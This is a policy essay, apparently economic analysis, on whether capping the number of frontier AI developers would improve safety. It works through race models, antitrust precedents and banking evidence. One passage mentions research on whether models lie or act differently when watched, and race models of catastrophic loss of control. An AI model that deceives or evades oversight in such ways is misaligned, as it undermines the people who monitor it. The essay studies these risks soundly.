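In telephone equipment, the business the lawsuit was about, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so an inventor could use Bell's patents for free and still have no one to sell to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

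This partly supports the case for a small field. The decree increased invention by outsiders without breaking up Bell or adding another telephone company, so access to a dominant company's technology can provide some of the benefits of competition. But outsiders gained only in markets that the decree had closed to Bell. Frontier developers sell directly to programmers, hospitals and law firms, and compete with many of the companies that build on their models. Patents are also already public, while sharing a frontier model's weights or training methods on the same terms would spread the capability that supporters of a small field want to contain.

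Bell's record fits both Arrow and Schumpeter. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, credits AT&T's monopoly profits with giving Bell Labs the freedom to do basic science. But AT&T also withheld the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable because it feared they would undermine its business. A developer that can afford long-term research and is willing to withhold inventions may therefore not be good for safety. AT&T withheld the inventions that threatened its profits, and those are not necessarily the ones that threaten the public.

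### When extra firms are a waste

There can be economic reasons to have fewer firms even if nobody is worried about safety. Companies racing for the same discovery may all pay for research that only one of them needed to do. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, a laboratory costs 20 to run, and each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to win the whole prize. One laboratory produces an expected net gain of 30 for society (50 minus 20). Two produce 35 (75 minus 40), because the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%. With three the gain drops to 27.5, and with four to about 14.

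The fourth laboratory would still open, because its expected prize is just over 23 and its cost is 20. It counts the whole prize it might win, including the part it takes from the other three. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, identified two sources of waste in races of this kind. Each company spends more than would be best for the group, and too many companies may join.

The result depends on the laboratories trying different things. If they all use the same method, so that they succeed or fail together, a second laboratory leaves the chance of success at 50% and reduces the net gain from 30 to 10. It would still open, because its expected prize of 25 would exceed its cost. If their methods differ, the second laboratory is worth having. *The simple economics of research portfolios* argues more generally that society usually gains from several parallel projects on a problem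 whose solution is uncertain. Letina finds in *The road not taken* that a merger reduces both duplicated research and the variety of projects. A limit on AI developers would probably do the same, and its effect on innovation would depend on which reduction was larger.

A market can also have too many sellers of a finished product. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed this for companies that sell the same product, pay a fixed cost to enter and charge more than each unit costs to make. Part of a newcomer's revenue comes from customers it takes from existing companies. Those sales benefit the newcomer but add nothing for society, which still bears the cost of setting up another company.

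Suppose the price in a market is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. Each company pays a fixed cost of 400 and nothing to produce each unit. If N companies each choose how much to sell, given what the others are selling, each sells 100/(N + 1) units at a price of 100/(N + 1), for revenue of (100/(N + 1))². With four companies, each company's revenue is 20 × 20 = 400, which exactly covers the fixed cost. A fifth company would reduce each company's revenue to about 278, so entry stops at four.

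Total surplus is what customers would be willing to pay for everything they buy, minus the fixed costs. It equals 100Q − Q²/2 − 400N.

| Companies | Price | Quantity sold | Customers' gain | Companies' combined profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 2,100 | 3,350 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 | 1,422 | 3,644 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 2,813 | 675 | 3,488 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |

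Total surplus is highest with two companies, and it is higher even with a monopoly than with the four companies that free entry brings. The fourth company sells 20 units, but 15 of them come from the other three, each of which drops from 25 units to 20. The 5 extra units are worth 112.5 to customers and cost society 400. Mankiw and Whinston point out that a government could improve the outcome here by taxing entry, for instance with a licence fee.

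Customers, however, gain most with four companies. The two-company market is better overall only if a pound of profit counts as much as a pound saved by a customer. Competition authorities generally give customers' savings more weight than profits, which is one reason they rarely cite this theorem in favour of a merger.

The waste also depends on the fixed cost of entry. If entry cost 25 instead of 400, nineteen companies would enter when six would be best, but the loss would be about 235 instead of 444. The theorem is somewhat relevant at the frontier, where training is expensive and the leading models do similar things, but much less relevant to followers such as DeepSeek, whose training costs are far lower.

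The result can reverse when products differ. A newcomer cannot charge customers for the full benefit of a distinct product, so too few companies may enter. The proof also assumes that companies are identical, and *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, by Galera and colleagues, gives an example in which they differ and too few enter. These effects are hard to measure. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts, used data on audiences, advertising prices and stations in 135 American metropolitan areas, but had to infer the stations' running costs by assuming that anyone could enter. Frontier AI developers' costs are partly secret and change every few months.

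### Slower progress, higher prices and fewer ideas

A limit could slow the growth of AI's capabilities, raise prices and narrow access, or leave fewer groups working independently on safety. People who want a limit for safety's sake may welcome the slower growth, so they may see evidence that competition speeds up innovation as a reason to want less competition.

Economists usually want more research than companies choose to pay for, because some of the benefit goes to others. Griffith and Van Reenen note that most studies find this spillover larger than the waste from companies taking each other's customers. In AI, the spillover may include danger, since a published training method helps a careless developer as well as a hospital's supplier. People who expect faster AI progress to bring mostly medicines and cheaper services will see a limit on developers as a serious loss, while those who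 expect a catastrophe may see the delay as the limit's main benefit. The economic studies cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure patents and profits, and hardly any of the inventions in their data could have killed millions of people.

Higher prices are harder to defend on safety grounds. In the example, going from four companies to two raises the price by two-thirds and cuts use by a sixth. The customers who drop out are those least able or willing to pay, who are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Checking buyers' identities would be a more precise way to keep a model away from criminals than raising the price for everyone.

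Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute, uses the telegraph as a warning. By 1883 Western Union had bought most of its American competitors and was charging 38 cents for ten words, three times the price per word in England, where twenty words cost 25 cents. Frazier attributes the lower price to Europe's more competitive market, but Britain had nationalised its inland telegraph in 1870, so the cheaper service was also a monopoly. The comparison shows what a private monopoly can charge, but it is better evidence for public control of prices than for having more companies.

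Frazier's argument about rules is better. Regulators tend to treat new risks more severely than familiar ones, which can put a safer new product at a disadvantage. Suppose existing developers' method has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident and a new method has a 2% chance. Officials who have experience only with the old method might ask for years of evidence before approving the new one, and existing developers might not try it if their current approach already had approval.

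A cap on licences would make this worse. Even a newcomer that had proved its method safer could not get a licence unless a place was free. The government could let it replace the least safe licence holder, which would keep the number of licences fixed and the places open to challenge. But the newcomer might need a licence to build the large model that would prove its method safer. Regulators would then have to accept evidence from smaller models or let applicants run a supervised trial.

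Frazier concedes that having many frontier laboratories may make loss of control or theft of model weights more likely, and suggests that such worries explain why the Biden administration allegedly considered keeping the number low. Frazier still prefers competition, arguing that concentration is certain to cause stagnation while the harm from new technology is only potential. But stagnation is not certain, because the leading AI company has changed several times since August 2025 in a field of three or four, and the studies behind the inverted U give no reason to expect closely matched companies to stagnate.

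Corrigan argues for more developers on security grounds. If a few companies made nearly identical systems, they would create what Corrigan calls a digital monoculture, in which the same flaw or blind spot affects everybody. In July 2024, a fault at one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. Corrigan also fears technological surprise, and compares American AI developers to the three Detroit carmakers that lost ground in the 1970s to smaller, more efficient Japanese cars.

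Corrigan acknowledges that large companies control most of the money, data and computing power that frontier models need, and that the United States would probably lose ground to China if these companies weakened. But protecting them from competition could make them complacent, as the Defense Department has found with its few large contractors.

The paper's AI example fits poorly with its conclusion. Corrigan lists six well-funded American companies that all spent years building ever-larger language models, so their number did not produce much variety. DeepSeek worked out a more efficient approach because American export controls had limited its access to chips. A seventh American company with similar investors, similar chips and staff from the other six might add much less variety than one working under different constraints.

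The loss of variety matters most in safety research, because nobody yet knows which method will keep very capable AI under control. Suppose a good method is unfashionable, and each developer has an independent 20% chance of backing it. The chance that at least one does is 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. A larger field makes a good idea more likely to find a backer for the same reason it makes a reckless release more likely, since either takes only one developer. If all the developers made the same choice half the time, the chances would be 34% and 55%, so correlated decisions weaken both the safety argument for fewer developers and the innovation argument for more.

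A single large developer could in principle fund ten teams with different ideas and save money by sharing computers and results among them. But all ten teams would need approval from the same leaders, and if they rejected a researcher's idea, the researcher could not take it to a competitor.

### Developers or access

Variety in safety research does not always require more frontier developers. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can test whether it lies, helps with crimes or behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being watched. Studying the calculations inside a model requires its weights, but researchers can do much of this work on open-weight models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI system by comparing examples of its behaviour, an approach developers later used to train chatbots. The researchers worked with simulated robots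 and Atari games, which needed far less computing power than a frontier language model does today.

Some questions are harder to answer from outside a frontier developer. A dangerous ability may appear only in the largest models, and finding out when it emerged requires copies saved at different stages of training. Testing a new way of training a frontier model from scratch takes a frontier developer's computing power. A limit on the number of developers would harm this kind of research most, since three developers may be willing to try only three or four basic designs.

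Outside researchers also depend on the developer's goodwill. A company can withdraw access from someone who publishes embarrassing results, and with only a few developers the researcher has few alternatives. A law that limited the number of developers could give qualified researchers a right to examine models, including the saved copies, in secure facilities, and bar the company from vetoing what they publish. The company could still protect its weights from theft, though every additional person with access would add some risk.

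Two of Frazier's proposals for helping new companies could also preserve variety without any new frontier developers. One is joint research on problems that hold everyone back, including alignment, modeled on Sematech, an American consortium of chip makers. The other is public computing power, which CalCompute in California and Empire AI in New York both plan to offer to researchers and start-ups. Public clusters could support many safety teams, as long as a rule against new developers still let those teams train the medium-sized models they need for experiments.

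A good safety method from an outside researcher is of little use if the developers ignore it. After 1956, inventors of telephone equipment had free use of Bell's patents but could not sell to Bell's operating companies. A safety researcher with full access to three frontier models could likewise find that none of the developers will adopt their work. A regulator could require each licensed developer to set aside a share of its computing power for testing outside methods at full scale, and to publish the results. If a method worked and a developer still refused to use it, the regulator could ask why, and would have evidence that did not come from the developer alone.

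## Does each added developer make a race more dangerous?

The simplest calculation in favor of having few developers assumes that each one has a fixed chance of being careless. In most game-theoretic models, however, rivals make a developer more careless than it would be alone, and adding more rivals increases the effect. The size of the effect varies enormously with the assumptions, and under some conditions an extra developer makes the race safer.

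### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the first AI counts.

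A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m (µ in the original), with every value equally likely, so m sets how much capability matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so the most capable team usually wins when m is large, but a weak team can win by being reckless when m is small.

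Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back if

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

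The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (D/e), or to 1 if the lead is greater than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

More teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap at the top. The chance that the lead exceeds some amount x is (1 − x/m)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. Averaging the leader's risk over all possible leads gives, for two or more teams and e no greater than m,

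expected risk = 1 − (m / ((n + 1)e)) × (1 − (1 − e/m)ⁿ⁺¹).

With m = 2 and e = 1, the risk is about 42% with two teams, 53% with three, 67% with five and 82% with ten. A sole team would take every precaution because nobody could overtake it, so the second team adds the full 42 percentage points. Each further team adds less risk than the one before. The third adds about 11 points, the fourth and fifth an average of about 7 each, and the next five an average of about 3 each.

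Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. Halving it in a race of five cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, nearly as much as reducing the number of teams to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. The risk also depends on the technology. With m = 10 and e = 1, five teams run a risk of 22%, about half the risk that two teams run when m = 2. Nobody can choose m directly, but funders could favour lines of research in which teams gain little by being reckless.

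### When teams do not know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also studied two conditions in which the teams know less. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This was plausible in 2013, when research groups knew their budgets and staff but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Every team then chooses the same safety level, m/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

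In the second condition, called private information, each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they expect to win without taking risks. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three conditions, with m = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
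|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Three teams that have no idea where they stand are safer than two that know exactly. Today's frontier developers are much closer to full knowledge, the last column, because outside testers publish rankings of their models every few weeks. Hiding those results might make the race less dangerous, but secrecy can undermine the trust developers need to reach any agreement.

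Adding a team can lower the risk only under private information. A team of any given strength takes less care when it has more rivals. But weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be weak. With m = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams, 3.1% with three, 4.0% with five and 34% with ten.

The exception gives little support for adding developers. It applies where capability largely decides the race and the risk is already low, and in this example it disappears well before the number of teams reaches ten. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting up existing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember how capable the others were.

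### Which newcomers and which mergers matter

The formula averages over many possible races. In any single race with public information, the risk depends only on the gap between first and second. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, with e = 1. The lead is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. A newcomer at 1.0 doesn't change the risk, because the leader responds only to the team in second place. A newcomer at 1.5 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%.

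A strong enough newcomer can make a particular race safer. If the first two teams had been at 1.2 and 1.1, the risk would have been 90%. A newcomer at 1.9 would lead by 0.7 and could cut the risk to 30%. Newcomers increase the risk on average, but the harm comes from close rivals at the front. A rule that shut out Meta or Moonshot would make the race safer only if the excluded company would otherwise have come first or second.

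Armstrong and colleagues call encouraging mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but their model implies that some mergers would increase the risk. If three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the leader absorbs the runner-up and stays at 1.6, its lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the two followers merge instead and reach 1.5, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Both mergers leave two teams, but competition authorities would usually object more to the safer one, because it joins the two largest companies.

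### One unsafe team is enough

In the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams copy whatever has paid off for others instead of calculating carefully. A race lasts many rounds, and in each round a team can develop safely, at some cost, or unsafely and faster. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which is split if teams tie. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

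Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close enough to outweigh any income along the way. Let p be the chance that a team that is always unsafe suffers a setback. If every team is unsafe, they all collect the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − p. They would all do better being safe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 33%. This threshold is the same for any number of teams.

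It does affect what the teams actually do. A safe team wins only if every one of its rivals is safe too, whereas an unsafe team shares the prize only with other unsafe ones. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(1.5 × N × H),

where N is the number of teams and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. The threshold is 78% with two teams, 88% with three, 94% with five and 98% with ten. Between 33% and the threshold, the teams would all gain from safety but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and say that regulation is needed there. It widens with N because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

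This result gives only limited support for keeping the field small. If a team that always cuts corners has a 50% chance of a setback, unsafe development takes over whether there are two teams or five. Going from five teams to two changes the prediction only when that chance is between 78% and 94%. Over most of the dilemma zone, regulators would have to deal with unsafe conduct even in a race between two teams.

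The argument also changes when the prize is far off. Teams then depend on the income from each round, and they may be more cautious than is good for them. If setbacks are unlikely, Han and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage risk-taking. This advice applies under a wider range of conditions when there are more teams, because each team pays for its own precautions while they all share the same revenue. But the model measures welfare by what the teams earn, so it leaves out harm to the public. Anyone worried about a catastrophe that harms people outside the industry would want caution in more cases than the model recommends.

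Both models assume that every team competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers connected in various patterns. Arranging developers in a regular grid hardly changed how often they behaved unsafely, but unsafe behaviour became much rarer when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. This effect might make a large industry with a few influential companies safer, but we can infer little from it about three or four frontier developers, which all compete with one another.

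### Models of the present race

Two papers from 2026 examine how the number of developers affects their use of money and chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

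Also, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Firms in a crowded race therefore do not drop out as it becomes more dangerous.

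Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of developers. Below the critical number, extra resources reduce the risk because each firm can take more precautions, while above it they make the race more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. By this reasoning, if a government kept the field small, also restricting the developers' chips could increase the risk.

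*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The figures come from another group's scenario and Gan's own assumptions, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

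Adding developers makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model. If a newcomer doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace, each developer races harder because it bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates. If each newcomer adds danger of its own, each developer may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In the same model, developers can reduce the danger by slowing down, without any of them leaving the field. If all three follow a common limit on the share of computing power they put into capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. Full openness would have the same effect on pace. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan accepts that real developers publish late, keep some work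 private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they release.

Two rivals may slow down even without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises steadily, for instance because alignment research improves. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold. If the firms are level and only a little above it, both pause. If they are further above it, both race, probably because each further step then adds less danger.

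Gan reports that hidden capabilities make such pauses harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The results may differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so knowing their positions only shows the runner-up how close it is. In a continuing race, that knowledge also lets each firm see whether the other is keeping to the pause.

### Changing the prize instead of the field

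Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers would promise to give a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. This would change what developers gain by winning the race without changing how many compete. Losing would be less bad for a developer, because part of the winner's profits would go to causes the loser also valued.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong's model. Let t be the share of the prize that developers pledge. Let g be how bad they consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

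(1 − t)/(1 − tg).

If g is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% halves enmity (0.375/0.75 = 0.5). In the earlier race of five, that cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. A pledge of the whole prize would remove enmity and, in the model, the risk.

Developers might sign such a pledge out of self-interest, because a disaster would hurt them too. With m = 2 and e = 0.5, two developers would both gain from pledging everything if g were below about 0.4. With five developers, the limit rises to about 0.67. Five developers would then sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory, because an unrestrained race among five is so dangerous.

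When there are more developers, they therefore have a stronger reason to agree, but agreement is also harder to reach. Bova and colleagues deal with free riders by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. That protects signatories from being exploited, but it also gives each developer a veto. They find that a leader that later learned of its advantage would like a smaller pledge but would usually still prefer the original clause to none.

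The harder problem is enforcement, since a company that had become extremely rich by winning the race might be able to defy the courts. Giving the profits to charity may also do little to reassure a developer that dreads a rival's victory because of the rival's values or the government behind it.

### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward.

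A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

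Much as in Armstrong's model, the rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize, at a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points.

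Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer behavior at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). The 10% treatment, added later, differed from the other two by a d of 0.34 and 0.32. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

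The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis done after those predictions had failed. The clearest result of that analysis is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates point the other way for players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. The title therefore emphasizes the weaker of the two findings.

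Every race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had two players, so it cannot show whether a third would have made people more reckless. Adding players might increase recklessness through copying, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody who sets a bad example. But each player would also see more Safe choices to copy. In addition, the experiment's setbacks hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

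Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used language models in races with two to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could reproduce the rules but failed to track the state of the race, so it is unclear how much their choices reflect strategy. Neither study compares people racing in pairs with people racing in larger groups, the comparison most relevant to a cap on the number of developers.

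### Which assumptions the result depends on

Armstrong and colleagues assume one prize, precautions whose only drawback is lost speed, no special penalty for causing a disaster, and a fixed number of teams. The table shows the effect of changing each of the first three assumptions separately. Information is public and m = 2 throughout, and enmity is 1 unless the table gives another figure.

| Version of the race | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
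|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 42% | 67% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 23% | 45% |
| Losing hardly matters (e = 0.1) | 5% | 12% |
| The first 0.4 of safety costs no speed | 16% | 31% |
| Causing a disaster brings a penalty as large as the prize | 11% | 23% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, often about twice as dangerous. But in three of the four altered versions, five teams are safer than two are under the original assumptions. The benefit of having fewer teams also shrinks, from 25 percentage points to as little as 7.

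A developer loses more by coming second if the race has a finish. So far it has not had one, since companies that lost the lead could try to win it back. If that continues, enmity in the model's sense is low and the number of developers matters little. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think some future lead will be permanent, which would push enmity towards 1. In Gan's calculations with three developers, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination in the main scenario, and 44% in a milder one.

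The assumption about speed matters even more, because it determines whether the number of developers matters at all. Some precautions attract business, since customers prefer a model that does not delete their files. If the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down, no team gains by dropping it, and with e = 1 the leader can choose 0.4 plus its lead. If every precaution won more business than it lost, all teams would choose complete safety, and ten teams would be as safe as two. The most demanding precautions seem unlikely to win that much business. Holding back a finished model for six months to look for rare dangers earns nothing from customers who want it now.

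A penalty has a similar effect. Suppose a developer that causes a disaster loses an extra 1, as much as it would have gained from success. Winning with safety s is then worth s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which is negative when s is below 0.5. With e = 1, losing the race is worth 0, so no team will cut its safety below 0.5 to win. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 plus its lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the penalty has to fall on the developer responsible. If a catastrophe would hurt a company equally whoever caused it, that harm cancels out when the company compares going first with letting someone else go first. Liability still affects the choice, because the company avoids it by letting someone else go first. The paper analyses two identical players but argues that the shared harm also cancels out with more.

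But a company cannot pay damages after a disaster that bankrupts it, and no one can enforce them if the disaster destroys the courts. For the worst cases, a penalty would have to come earlier, through fines for skipped tests or compulsory insurance. Reputation could also help if customers could tell which developer was careless before anything went wrong.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of teams. It compares a race that has always had five teams with one that has always had two, and does not describe how a government would get from five to two. If a cap let two developers continue publicly and drove the other three to continue elsewhere, the race would still have five. Even a cap that worked at first might not last, because followers could catch up with leaders that slowed down.

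## Do firms act more safely when they have fewer rivals?

Models of an AI race predict that rivals make a developer less careful, but the size of the effect comes from the modellers' assumptions. Nobody has yet measured it for frontier AI. Economists have measured how competition affects safety in other industries, and the results vary by industry.

### Banks that have something to lose

Banking is the closest precedent for limiting entry on purpose. An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, and for much of the twentieth century many states also restricted new branches and kept out banks from other states. A bank's charter value is the value of the future profits its owners would lose if it failed. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains that charter value can arise when banks do something other financial firms do not and newcomers have trouble entering the market.

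A hypothetical bank has $100 million in deposits, on which it pays 4% a year. Prudent loans reliably earn 10% a year. Risky loans have a 90% chance of earning 15% and a 10% chance of bankrupting the bank, in which case the government's deposit insurance repays the depositors. After paying depositors, the bank makes $6 million a year from prudent loans and an average of $9.9 million (0.9 × $11 million) from risky ones. A year of risky lending therefore raises the owners' expected profit by $3.9 million, but it carries a 10% chance of losing all later profits. If the owners value each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, those later profits are worth $54 million. The expected loss of $5.4 million exceeds the gain, so the bank chooses prudent loans.

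New rivals then force the bank to pay depositors 7%. The bank now earns only $3 million if it is prudent and $7.2 million if it gambles, a gain of $4.2 million. Its later profits have fallen in value to $27 million, so the expected loss from gambling is $2.7 million. Because the gain exceeds this loss, the bank gambles. In this example, it does so whenever the deposit rate is above 5.5%.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether this mechanism helped explain the troubles of American banks in the 1980s. The study followed 85 large bank holding companies from 1971 to 1986 and measured charter value by the ratio of market value to book value. Companies with higher ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors considered them safer. But good managers could produce both a high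 market value and a low risk of failure, even without protection from competition.

Regulators usually try to discourage gambling by making bank owners put in more of their own money. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), showed that because this capital is expensive, holding more of it lowers future profits and gives the owners less to lose. In the example with a 7% deposit rate, if the bank must add $10 million of capital that costs 15% a year, the gain from gambling falls from $4.2 million to $3.55 million, but the expected loss also falls, from $2.7 million to $2.25 million, so the bank still gambles.

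Hellmann and colleagues therefore recommend limiting deposit rates as well. A ceiling of 5% would make the bank in the example prudent again without closing any competitor. Repullo's model is more favourable to capital rules because banks recover the cost of extra capital by paying depositors less. This preserves their charter value, so strict enough capital rules can keep banks prudent without a ceiling. In both models, regulators can change a firm's incentives without setting the number of firms.

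### Why a monopoly bank can have riskier borrowers

The charter-value argument assumes that the bank alone chooses how risky its loans are. In 2005 the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolo pointed out that borrowers also choose, and that a bank with little competition can charge them more interest. For example, a borrower who needs 100 might have two possible projects, one that returns 120 for certain and one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 5%, the safe project leaves the borrower 15 and the risky one an average of 12.5. At 14%, the safe project leaves 6 and the risky one 8, so the borrower chooses the risky one. More competition among banks would lower interest rates and make lending safer.

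In a 2010 model by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo, the risk of bank failure can fall as the first few competitors arrive and then rise as more join. It can rise because competition lowers interest rates, and a bank uses the interest from borrowers who repay to cover its losses on those who default. If a bank lends 100 to each of 100 borrowers and five of them repay nothing, it loses 500. The other 95 pay 1,330 in interest at 14%, but only 475 at 5%, which does not cover the loss.

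A cap on AI developers could cause a similar problem. If the licensed companies charged much more, some customers would switch to cheaper open-weight models, whose safeguards they could remove. The average user's model might then become less safe even if the licensed companies became more careful.

### What happened when banks gained competitors

Some of the best evidence that competition makes banks less safe comes from the nineteenth century. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck (2022) studied a rule that required new national banks to have $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. When a census put a town above 6,000, only new banks faced the higher requirement. Carlson and colleagues could therefore compare otherwise similar towns with different barriers to entry. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew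 more, but banks also took more risks and failed more often.

The barrier in that study resembles a costly licence that existing AI developers already hold. The federal government did not yet insure deposits, so the result does not depend on insured depositors ignoring their bank's risks. However, the failure of a small-town bank mostly hurt its owners, customers and neighbours, so the study provides little evidence about how a company treats dangers to people it has no dealings with.

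American states opened their markets to out-of-state banks at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, and studies disagree about how this affected bank risk. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin found that banks exposed to more competition took more risk, partly because their profits and charter values fell. Martin Goetz studied the same deregulation and found that competition made banks more stable and profitable and improved the quality of their loans. The reforms also let banks spread their lending over more places, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of new competitors.

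In 2016 Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies of bank competition and stability. The average effect was close to zero. The studies defined competition and stability in different ways, so the average could hide real effects in opposite directions. Still, these results give a government little reason to expect that having fewer banks would, in general, make banking much safer. The case is stronger for a particular barrier to competition that makes staying in business more valuable.

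### What a developer would lose with its licence

A scarce licence to develop frontier AI could work like a bank charter. A company with years of protected profits ahead would have more to lose from an accident that ended them. This incentive depends on the company losing its licence after an accident. A failed bank usually closes, but an AI developer can harm other people and stay in business.

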